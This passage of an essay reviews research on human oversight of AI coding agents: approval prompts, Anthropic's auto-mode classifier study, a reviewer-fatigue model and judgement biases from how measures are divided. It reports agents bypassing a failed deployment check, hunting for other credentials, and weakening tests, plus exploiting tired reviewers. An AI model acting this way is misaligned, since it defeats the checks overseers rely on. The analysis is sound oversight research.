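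### Grading, grouping and removing alerts

Staff sometimes reduce alerts on their own. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from devices that patients wear. Thirty of the studies reported mainly negative effects, and staff in some hospitals had deliberately switched alarms off. This stops the interruptions, but staff then miss every fault the alarms would have reported, so it is better for the organisation to choose which alerts to remove.

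One option is to grade alerts by severity and interrupt people only for the most serious. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes this as feasible in single-site studies, but feasibility doesn't show that it prevents harm. Alerts graded as severe can also be irrelevant. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 "very severe" alerts at a large teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88% of them, partly because the software ignored details of the individual patient. Grading also means that nobody is interrupted for a dangerous case if the system has rated it as minor. An agent's change to a single configuration line could easily be rated that way.

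Grouping combines alerts that share a cause. At the same teaching hospital, one pairing of two kinds of blood thinner produced half of all the alerts, so dealing with that pairing alone could have nearly halved the load. Ancker and colleagues recommend reducing repeats for the same patient, though they did not test this. In their data, clinicians who had dismissed a reminder once accepted about 12% of its later appearances, and hiding the repeats would have lost those acceptances. For drug alerts the figure was only 0.1%. The effect of hiding repeats could therefore differ widely between kinds of alert, which matters when deciding whether to suppress repeated permission prompts. Grouping can also hide a different fault among similar ones. If 39 agents fail because of a database fault and the fortieth fails because it has deleted a table, a single line reading "40 database errors" hides the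 deletion.

The last option is to remove alerts that nobody acts on. In a hospital study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The share accepted doubled from 7% to 14%, but this does not prove that the pharmacists became more attentive. If they accepted 70 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removed 500 that they always dismissed, the same 70 would be 14% of the remaining 500. To show that removal reduces fatigue, researchers would have to find that people accept more of the alerts that were kept, or make fewer harmful overrides.

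Removing ignored alerts is also safe only if people were right to ignore them. Nearly a third of the overrides examined in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* were inappropriate, so a hospital that deleted alerts based only on how often doctors dismissed them could lose some that doctors should have heeded. At the teaching hospital, pharmacists provided a partial safeguard by reviewing some of the overridden alerts afterwards. They recommended a change in 3.2% of these cases, and prescribers accepted 79% of the recommendations. A team that monitors agents could likewise review a sample of dismissed alerts before retiring the rule that produced them.

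## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Unlike an alert, a permission prompt stops the agent until a person decides whether to approve its next action. Most of these actions are harmless. A developer using a coding agent may answer dozens or even hundreds of these prompts a day.

### From the command to the click

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a code repository. The model writes a command that deletes every branch whose name matches a pattern. In manual mode, the software checks whether it may run the command without asking. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), file reads, searches and other tools that can't change anything run without a prompt, and users can add standing rules for other commands. Neither exception covers this command, so the agent stops and shows it to the user,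 who can refuse it, approve it once, or approve it and ask not to see such prompts again.

To answer well, the user has to work out which branches match, whether any are on the shared server, and whether a colleague still needs any of them. Anthropic's incident log includes a case where an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches.

The approval prompt itself rarely helps the user much. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in working products show the raw command on a single line. Requests to edit a file may include a diff, and requests to approve a plan may include a description. Even a short command can have effects that the user can't see from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script, where approval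 lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The paper also examined 290 failure reports and found that 105 involved a weakness in the user's review. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (some reports involved both).

Auto mode, which Anthropic made the default on several of its plans in August 2026, sends the command not to the user but to a classifier, another AI model that decides whether to block it. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. If it blocks the command, the agent looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to prompting the user for approval.

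### What the approval rate shows

In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), which takes such a high rate as a sign that many users click by reflex.

The rate alone can't establish that. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a user who reads every prompt and never makes a mistake approves 99% of them. As with doctors who override alerts, which requests people refuse matters more than how many. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users have become less careful, or that agents propose fewer bad commands. Users also change which prompts they see. Anthropic reports that 62% had used a mode that turns prompts off or told the software to stop asking about a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

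Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long people take to review. Reviewers may be paying less attention if review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or if review time doesn't rise when the actions become more complex.

Surveys give more direct evidence, although people may overstate how careful they are. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. About 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One developer interviewed for the study complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

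This inattention is selective, as about 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is a sensible way to save effort when the type of request reveals the risk, but it would not help with the setup script.

Careful code review doesn't guarantee careful approval of actions either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of at least one security incident or worrying practice were more likely to approve some actions without close review (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often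 and how long people had used agents, but a survey can't show what caused it.

### Refusing plans and refusing commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This difference alone is not enough to conclude that people review better when they approve a larger unit of work.

But a larger unit would be rejected more often even if people were no more attentive. Suppose that users object to 3% of individual actions, that a plan covers 16 actions, and that users reject the plan if they object to any of them. If the objections are independent, the share of plans they reject is:

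1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 0.39

Real objections are not independent, and nobody has reported how many actions a typical plan covers. The calculation shows only that the same level of scrutiny could produce both rates.

Plans also differ from commands because they describe what the agent thinks the user wants and how it intends to do it, and users have opinions about both. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in when an agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 54% when it picks a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% said they step in because of a risky or destructive command. Users can catch the first two kinds of problem in a plan, when changing course takes little work. Rejecting a plan may also just be part of drafting it, whereas refusing a command is more like stopping the agent. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues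 described planning as a negotiation in which they ask the agent why it needs two classes or why it laid out the folders in a certain way.

How actions are presented probably matters too. Developers who inspect diffs were less likely to let through four types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. This is only a correlation, and developers who inspect diffs may simply be more careful, but it hints that approval of single actions can improve without grouping them into larger units.

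*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a larger unit of approval than the single action. Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user had authorised. One group approved actions individually, while another first set four standing rules, each of which could cover many actions. In an initial sample of 94 people, the group with rules, which had only 16 members, blocked 25 percentage points less of the overreach. Salerno and colleagues report that this group set most of its rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to participants as prompts. The group then approved 67% of the overreach it was shown, compared with 40% in the group without rules. This counts against the idea that larger units are better in themselves, but it doesn't prove that writing rules made people careless,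 because the two groups saw different sets of prompts.

An experimenter could separate the effect of batch size from that of content by showing everyone the same commands and explanations, one at a time to some people and in groups of ten to others. Mitchell and colleagues recommend something like the grouped version, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents it as one diff. This only suits actions that people can undo, because the reviewer would see a deletion only after the files were gone.

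Approving a plan can't replace approving actions, because agents take steps they didn't plan. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. In another, a safety check stopped a deployment, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Neither action would have been in a plan, since both were responses to something that went wrong.

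### One dangerous command in each session

To compare its classifier with people, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

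The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them blocked, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Person blocked it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

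If a command had to pass both the person and the classifier, the two together would have stopped 943 dangerous commands (89.6%), six more than the classifier alone. Stopping those six would have required prompting the person for every action. Even this small gain assumes that people would stay as alert if a classifier were also checking the commands, which research on automation bias gives some reason to doubt.

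People and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. People blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed (six of 116). If their errors had been independent, people would have blocked about 16 of the 116. Some of these commands were presumably hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like the drop in detection that psychologists find during long monitoring tasks, or like desensitisation to repeated alerts. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised session length or when the dangerous command appeared. People who click through prompts quickly may get through more of them, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. A fairer test would place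 the dangerous command at random and have everyone answer the same number of prompts.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and fewer interruptions make the product more attractive. The company also commissioned the study and chose which results to publish. The numbers may be right, but they need outside replication. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a programmer and independent commentator on AI tools, agrees that approving constant prompts doesn't make people safe. He also points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in the content an agent reads.

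The testers had none of their own code at risk, and some may mainly have wanted to finish the session. Developers might be more careful on their own machines, or less careful because nobody is evaluating them there. In the experiment with the simulated day, people who approved actions individually blocked about 60% of the overreach. But supervising was their only task, and about seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so they had good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among possibly dozens of ordinary ones. Hit rates for approval prompts evidently depend a great deal on the setting, so the 13.6% figure won't hold everywhere.

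A more serious gap is that Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier. Someone who refused every command would have caught all 1,053. In the company's March tests on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, so it probably didn't reach 89% by blocking indiscriminately. For people, the nearest figure is the 3% of prompts that ordinary users refuse. If the testers refused safe commands at that rate, they were about four and a half times as likely to refuse a dangerous one. That gives a sensitivity of about 0.8, compared with 3.7 for people looking for tools in cluttered displays. The sensitivity may be low because many testers were not reading the commands at all, but the calculation uses a false alarm rate from a different group of people.

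The choice of commands may also have favoured the classifier, because a list of rules can describe "clearly dangerous" commands. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 harmful actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR" doesn't obviously permit an agent to overwrite a project's shared history. Users have the advantage of knowing what they meant, which the experiment hardly tested. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and in August it still recommended personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

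These objections limit how far the exact figures apply elsewhere, but manual approval still looks unreliable. Even if developers on their own projects caught dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did, they would miss nearly half.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, however, and those who stay with manual approval may be doing riskier work. The figures also depend on which sessions get flagged. If blocked attempts tend to trigger a flag, for example, the auto mode group would contain many sessions in which nothing harmful happened, lowering its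 rate of harm. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in either group.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If people approve more carelessly as prompts accumulate, an automatic check that passes fewer cases to them might make a system safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this. An automatic check gives each action a risk score and either lets it run or escalates it, which means passing it to a human reviewer. With n for the number of actions escalated so far and C for the reviewer's capacity, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is:

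the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), once n exceeds C

The reviewer catches every problem until the number of reviews exceeds their capacity, C. If C is 25, the chance of catching a problem is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran this model on 125 agent actions. With a capacity of 25, the safest setting escalated 64% of them, and 42% of the dangerous actions still got through. When the check escalated everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through.

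An invented example with smaller numbers shows why. Suppose 10 of the 125 actions are dangerous, and the check ranks 8 of them among the 25 most suspicious actions and all 10 among the top 80. The reviewer sees the dangerous actions spread evenly among the others.

| Actions escalated | Dangerous ones among them | Average chance of catching each | Dangerous ones caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 100% | 8.0 |
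| 80 | 10 | 65% | 6.5 |
| 125 | 10 | 48% | 4.8 |

When the check escalates only 25 of the 125 actions, the reviewer never sees the two dangerous ones it let run. Escalating all 125 would show the reviewer those two, but also 98 safe actions that use up the attention needed for the rest. The safest escalation rate is the point where the added fatigue starts to outweigh the benefit of catching more dangerous actions.

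This result depends on the quality of the check as well as on fatigue. If the check ranked actions at random, its top 25 would contain only two dangerous ones, and escalating everything would catch the most. Fewer prompts are therefore justified only if the check is clearly better than chance.

Turan says the curve is an assumption. Nobody fitted the slope, the 20% floor or the capacity to data from real people. The model's reviewer is perfect when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in a session, which is below the model's floor. The model also has no breaks, so the reviewer never recovers. Turan deliberately chose hard cases, so two thirds of the 125 actions count as dangerous, and one person decided which ones were dangerous. Three AI models playing different kinds of reviewer agreed only moderately on the same actions. The 64% figure is therefore no guide to how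 a real system should be set. The general shape is more believable, given how people respond to frequent alerts, but it still needs a study with human reviewers.

Anyone who can make an agent generate many requests could also exploit a tired reviewer by hiding a harmful request among them.

### Shortcuts that developers take

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, most of them at Microsoft, who described several shortcuts for reviewing finished work when they can't check everything. The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and leave open which are worth keeping.

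Some developers treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. One explained that bad test results are easier to spot than bad code. Another thought developers could ignore the code as long as people reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them. That condition is hard to meet, because the tests have to cover everything the user wants and the agent must not be able to weaken them to get a pass. In the gym experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, every silent defect passed the automatic checks. Relying on tests is most reasonable for a function with a precise specification, and least reasonable when the agent wrote both the code and the tests from the same misunderstanding.

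Other developers assumed the agent did what its plan said. One looked only at the plan and the result, and didn't care what happened in between. This saves a lot of reading and works well enough for judging the design, as long as the agent keeps to the plan. Quickly comparing the files the plan mentions with the files that changed would catch some departures.

Many developers skimmed the agent's work by looking at the names of new functions, its summary of the changes, or a diagram they had asked it to draw. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it is unlikely to reveal a wrong calculation inside a necessary one. Several developers let agents run freely on prototypes and reviewed more strictly when the code had to fit into an existing system. One approved every line of such code because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked.

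Trusting the agent in areas the developer doesn't know is the hardest shortcut to defend. One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but a beginner can't easily tell plausible code from correct code. Another developer gave the same task to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence, but the agents may make the same mistakes, just as two human readers tend to miss the same faults. Trust may be good enough for an experiment that nobody depends on, but for anything else a colleague who knows the language would be a better check.

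The people interviewed were heavy users of agents at well-funded companies, so they are not typical. They mostly gave their agents small tasks, where shortcuts are safer than on long runs. All of these shortcuts come after the agent has acted. If a command copied a password to an outside server, the tests would still pass and the diff would look normal, so only a check or restriction in place before the command ran could have prevented the leak.

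## How the granularity of measures changes judgement

The size of the unit people judge may partly explain why Claude Code users refuse plans far more often than single commands. Granularity is how finely something is divided when people measure, show or judge it. For example, a safety report can give one figure or forty, and a grader can mark an essay as a whole or sentence by sentence. Most experiments on granularity come from medicine, finance and decision analysis, so applying their findings to reviewers of AI agents takes some inference.

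### Listing what could go wrong

Suppose one reviewer estimates the chance that an agent will cause an incident this month, and another estimates the chance that it will leak a password, delete a table, overspend its budget or cause any other incident this month. According to support theory, the second reviewer will tend to give the higher number, even though both are estimating the chance of the same event.

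Tversky and Koehler introduced this theory in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. With s for support, the judged probability of A as opposed to B is:

P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

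Now divide the description of A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, that cover the same event. The theory calls this unpacking, and assumes that the parts have at least as much support together as the original had:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Unpacking A therefore tends to raise its judged probability, and unpacking B tends to lower it.

*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Everyone knew that the patient had only one condition and that the answers should add up to 100%.

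| Average probability | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 19% | 15% |
| Everything else | 50% | 69% |

(The ectopic pregnancy figures are 100% minus the other two.) On the short list, everything else had as much support as the two named diagnoses combined. On the long list, it had 69 ÷ 31 = 2.2 times as much. If support for those two diagnoses stayed the same, naming three more possibilities more than doubled the support for everything else.

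A list can remind people of things they had forgotten, or it can make things they already knew more prominent. Few doctors would forget appendicitis in a patient like this, so prominence probably explains much of the result. Redelmeier and colleagues also ran an experiment in which forgetting was hardly possible. They told 52 physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack and asked each to estimate the chance of one of four outcomes.

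| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The man can have only one of these outcomes, so the total should be 100%. Each physician apparently gave too much weight to the outcome in the question and too little to the three unnamed ones. When medical students judged only whether the same man would survive his stay or die during it, their average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. People underrate alternatives that a question lumps together, rather than simply overrating whatever it asks about.

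The effect can extend to decisions. In a final experiment, 148 medical students read about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. One version mentioned sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and the other also mentioned four more serious conditions. Of the students who read the short version, 20% would have ordered a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who read the long one.

The students may have taken the longer list as a hint. Redelmeier and colleagues reply that the Tel Aviv physicians knew that others were judging different outcomes, so the question gave them no reason to think their own outcome likely. That is a good answer for the heart attack, but it doesn't deal with the brain scan, where a student could reasonably wonder why a haematoma was mentioned at all. The evidence on probabilities is therefore stronger than the evidence on decisions.

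A list of possible failures is useful if it includes some that the reviewer would have missed. It can also cause undue alarm, especially when a form lists eight ways for a run to go wrong and has one box for "no problem". Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. Asking for frequencies may help too, and a form could ask how many of the next 100 runs will end in each kind of incident. *Support Theory* reports that the amount by which people's estimates for the parts exceed their estimate for the whole is smaller when they judge frequencies than when they judge probabilities.

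### How many boxes the form has

Some of the Stanford answers were close to an even split across the options. With six options, an even split would give each 17%, and the four that make up "everything else" would get 67% in total. The doctors gave gastroenteritis 16% and everything else 69%. With three options, an even split would give each 33%. The doctors gave gastroenteritis 31%, but they gave everything else 50%. The number of options may have pulled their answers towards equal shares, even though they had medical knowledge to draw on.

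Psychologists call this pull partition dependence. When people have no other information, they treat each possibility as equally likely, and the wording of a question influences how many possibilities they consider. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, one for each day. Fox and Rottenstreich reported in 2003 that people gave lower probabilities when the wording suggested seven.

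In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four earlier studies with 603 Americans. About half answered questions worded to suggest two possibilities, and the rest answered questions worded to suggest several.

| Question | Average with two possibilities | Average with several | Even split across several |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day out of seven | 32% | 27% | 14% |
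| A group of five days out of seven | 57% | 67% | 71% |
| One job applicant out of ten | 60% | 48% | 10% |
| One company out of thirty | 20% | 18% | 3% |

The longer wording raised the estimate in the second row. If it had only made people more cautious, it would have lowered that estimate too. The job question is perhaps closest to a reviewer's work, because people had some evidence about the applicant from reading part of a recommendation letter. The wording still moved their average by 12 percentage points.

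The effects were mostly smaller than in the original studies, and the difference for companies was not statistically significant. The wording had no detectable effect on what people chose. Given a choice between a smaller certain payment and a larger uncertain one, 21% took the uncertain one under the first wording and 24% under the second, compared with 23% and 11% in the original study. Designers of incident forms should expect the number of boxes to change people's estimates, but they have less reason to expect it to change what people do next.

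Two models describe how people combine evidence with an even split. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a judgement as a weighted mix. With w for the weight a person gives to their own evidence, e for the probability that this evidence suggests, and M for the number of possibilities they consider, the judged probability is:

w × e + (1 − w) × 1/M

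Suppose a reviewer's evidence suggests a 10% chance that an agent failed because it lacked a permission. The reviewer gives that evidence a weight, w, of 0.7 and the remaining 0.3 to an even split across the M options on the form. If the form offers only two options, missing permission or not, the reviewer's estimate is 22%. If it lists ten possible causes, the same reviewer's estimate is 10%. A reviewer who knows the system well might have a w of 0.95, and the two estimates would be 12% and 10%. This smaller gap fits *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a model in which the even split matters more when people know less. The number of options would then matter most for new kinds of failure, where reviewers most need a good estimate.

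Grouping can affect what people choose as well as what they estimate. Ding and Feldman describe a study in which people chose sweets from several bowls and spread their choices across the bowls. Of two attempts to repeat that study, one succeeded and one failed. In another study, when job applicants were grouped by gender, nationality or university, people chose a more varied set on that criterion, and experienced recruiters did the same. A reviewer who picks traces to audit from folders may likewise take a few from each, even if one folder holds most of the risky runs.

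### Splitting "safety" into four

When people compare AI systems on several criteria, they have to decide how much each criterion counts. Decision analysts often do this with a value tree, which divides a broad goal into objectives and each objective into attributes they can score. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) gave people trees with the same three objectives but varied the number of attributes from three to six. People gave significantly more weight to the parts of the tree with more detail, a tendency called splitting bias.

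Suppose a reviewer is choosing between two agents and considers safety and usefulness equally important. Agent A scores 90 for safety and 50 for usefulness, while Agent B scores 60 for safety and 90 for usefulness.

Agent A: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70

Agent B: 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 90 = 75

The reviewer prefers B. Somebody then replaces "safety" on the form with four measures: leaked data, destructive commands, unauthorised access and harmful content. "Usefulness" remains a single measure. Assume for simplicity that each agent scores the same on all four new measures as it did on safety. If the reviewer now gives all five measures equal weight, each gets 20%, so safety gets 80% in total.

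Agent A: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82

Agent B: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 66

Agent A now wins by a wide margin, although neither agent has changed and the reviewer has not decided to care more about safety. With one measure of usefulness and k measures of safety, all weighted equally, safety's share of the total weight is k ÷ (k + 1), or 90% with nine safety measures.

Few people would weight every measure exactly equally. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* models people as starting from equal weights and adjusting them too little. A reviewer who adjusted safety's weight only halfway from 80% to 50% would give it 65%. That would still reverse the choice in this example, because A overtakes B once safety's weight passes 57%.

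Setting the weights for safety and usefulness first, then dividing safety's 50% equally among its four measures (12.5% each), fixes the arithmetic. However, *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) mentions earlier experiments in which an attribute got more weight when it appeared higher up in the tree. So just moving "destructive commands" up beside "usefulness" may make it seem more important.

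Researchers disagree about how far splitting bias describes individuals. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen argue that group averages don't show what each person did, and that averages tend towards even weights anyway. If one reviewer gives safety 90% and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, which neither of them chose. An experiment that compares group averages before and after a split could therefore find a shift that comes partly from the averaging. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports that splitting an attribute can lower its weight as well as raise it. It suggests that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes, and much less how strongly they prefer one to another.

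Rankings alone can produce a large bias. Suppose a method turns a ranking into weights by giving one point to the last item, two to the next and so on. A reviewer who ranks safety above usefulness gives safety 2 points out of 3, or 67%. If safety is split into four measures and the reviewer still ranks them all above usefulness, they get 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14 points out of 15, or 93%.

Splitting a measure can also give reviewers a good reason to change their weights. A reviewer who had thought only of harmful content when weighing "safety" might see "destructive commands" and decide that 50% was too low. To distinguish this from splitting bias, the reviewer could ask whether they would defend the total weight on safety. If they give safety 80% on the new form but say that it matters no more than usefulness, the split probably caused the higher weight.

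### Ranges and units

Weights also depend on how much the options differ. A common scoring method gives the worst candidate on each measure 0 and the best 100. Suppose the share of safe runs ranges from 60% to 100% among the candidates, and a reviewer gives safety four times the weight of usefulness. The weaker candidates then drop out, leaving a range of 98% to 100%, so the 100 points for safety now represent two percentage points instead of forty. If every percentage point matters equally, safety's weight relative to usefulness should fall to a twentieth of what it was, which reduces its share of the total from 80% to about 17%.

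The weight on safety should fall because it applies to the difference between the candidates, and that difference has become small. This looks wrong to most people at first, since safety is as important as before. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports experiments in which people adjusted their weights by less than the theory requires when the range changed. The bias was smaller when the researchers used regression to obtain the weights than when people stated the ratios between them directly. Weber and colleagues similarly found somewhat less splitting bias with methods that calculate the weights from judgements of whole options. A team could therefore check the weights its reviewers state by also having them rate complete agents and calculating the weights from those ratings.

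Changing the units of a measure makes the numbers larger or smaller without changing the facts. For example, if one agent takes an unsafe action 0.2% of the time and another 0.3% of the time, the difference can be reported as 0.1 percentage points or as 100 per 100,000.

| How a report might put it | First agent | Second agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe actions | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |
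| Unsafe actions per 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unsafe actions per 100,000 | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| Unsafe actions relative to the first agent | 100% | 150% | 50% |

A reviewer who reacts to the size of the numbers could dismiss the difference in the first row but worry about the same difference in the third. Stating the expected number of unsafe actions at the company's actual scale would give the reviewer something more meaningful to judge. At 500,000 actions a month, the agents would take 1,000 and 1,500 unsafe actions, respectively.

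Units can also distort a calculated score if the software adds up raw figures. In a score that adds minutes of delay to the number of errors, switching from minutes to seconds makes delay count for 60 times as much. Rescaling every measure first avoids this, but then the weights depend on the range again.

### How often people look

People can divide results by time as well as by topic. A manager might see an agent's results after every task, once a day or once a month. *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods* (Gneezy and Potters, 1997) found that investors who evaluated their returns more often were more averse to risk. The usual explanation is myopic loss aversion, in which people mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains and judge each result separately.

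An invented bet shows how these work together. A coin toss wins £180 or loses £100, and the player feels each pound lost as strongly as two pounds gained. One toss has a value to the player of:

½ × 180 − ½ × 200 = −10

So the player refuses it. Two tosses judged by their combined result can win £360, win £80 or lose £200, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter:

¼ × 360 + ½ × 80 − ¼ × 400 = +30

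The player accepts two tosses together but would turn down either one alone. Judging the results together lets a gain cancel a loss before the player feels it.

*Evaluation Periods and Asset Prices in a Market Experiment* (Gneezy, Kapteyn and Potters, 2003) found the same pattern when people traded with one another. Risky assets sold for significantly more when traders got feedback less often and had less freedom to change their holdings. Trading in a market might have corrected individuals' mistakes, but it did not do so here. Because the experiment reduced both feedback and freedom, the higher prices can't be attributed to feedback alone.

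By analogy, a manager who gets a message after every failed run might withdraw an agent's permissions sooner than one who sees the same failures in a monthly total. A longer reporting period suits results that can offset one another, such as minutes saved and minutes lost, just as it is sensible to judge a series of bets by the total. Irreversible harm, such as a deleted database, needs to be reported immediately, because good edits elsewhere don't make up for it and a manager who relies on monthly totals could learn of it weeks late.

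More frequent feedback could also make people less cautious about AI. Investors see losses often, but someone reviewing a mostly reliable agent may see hundreds of successes before the first serious failure. In the visual search experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, constant feedback was associated with greater reluctance to report rare targets. The investment experiments don't show whether frequent feedback would make reviewers more or less cautious overall.

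### Marking a summary clause by clause

Researchers who grade AI writing can ask people to rate a whole answer, or have them judge each small part and then combine the results. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 162 papers on long summaries and found that nearly three quarters had no human evaluation. Of the 44 that did, 37 had people judge each summary as a whole, and only 12 reported how well the judges agreed.

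Krishna and colleagues compared the two methods on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, some written by people and some by the language models of the time. Raters judged whether each summary was faithful, meaning that the source supported what it said. In the coarse method, three people rated each summary as a whole, on a scale from 1 to 100 for the stories and a five-point scale for the articles. In the fine method, three people marked each clause as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the share of clauses marked faithful. The table gives the typical spread (standard deviation) among the three scores, out of 100.

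| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The finer method gave more precise results, with scores that were clearly closer together. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

Part of the improvement comes from averaging, though. A 227-word story summary has something like 20 clauses. If three people each marked 80% of the clauses as faithful completely at random, their scores would still have a spread of only about nine points:

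√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20) = 0.089

That is within the range of the fine-grained results. In a separate test with planted errors, the graders judged 93% of clauses correctly and agreed well with one another, so they were certainly not marking at random. But similar totals don't prove that people found the same faults, and a developer who has to fix a summary needs to know which clauses are wrong. Comparing the marks clause by clause would show directly whether people found the same faults.

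The comparison has other weaknesses. The coarse ratings of the stories came from an earlier study with different graders, so both the graders and the method differed. On a five-point scale, two graders who differ by one step are at least 20 points apart out of 100, which widens the spread for the articles.

The size of the unit also changes the score. A summary with ten sentences and 25 clauses, one of which is false, is 90% faithful when marked by sentence and 96% when marked by clause. A company could improve its published score by dividing the same text more finely. Scores are comparable only if everyone divides the text in the same way.

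### Grading only part of the text

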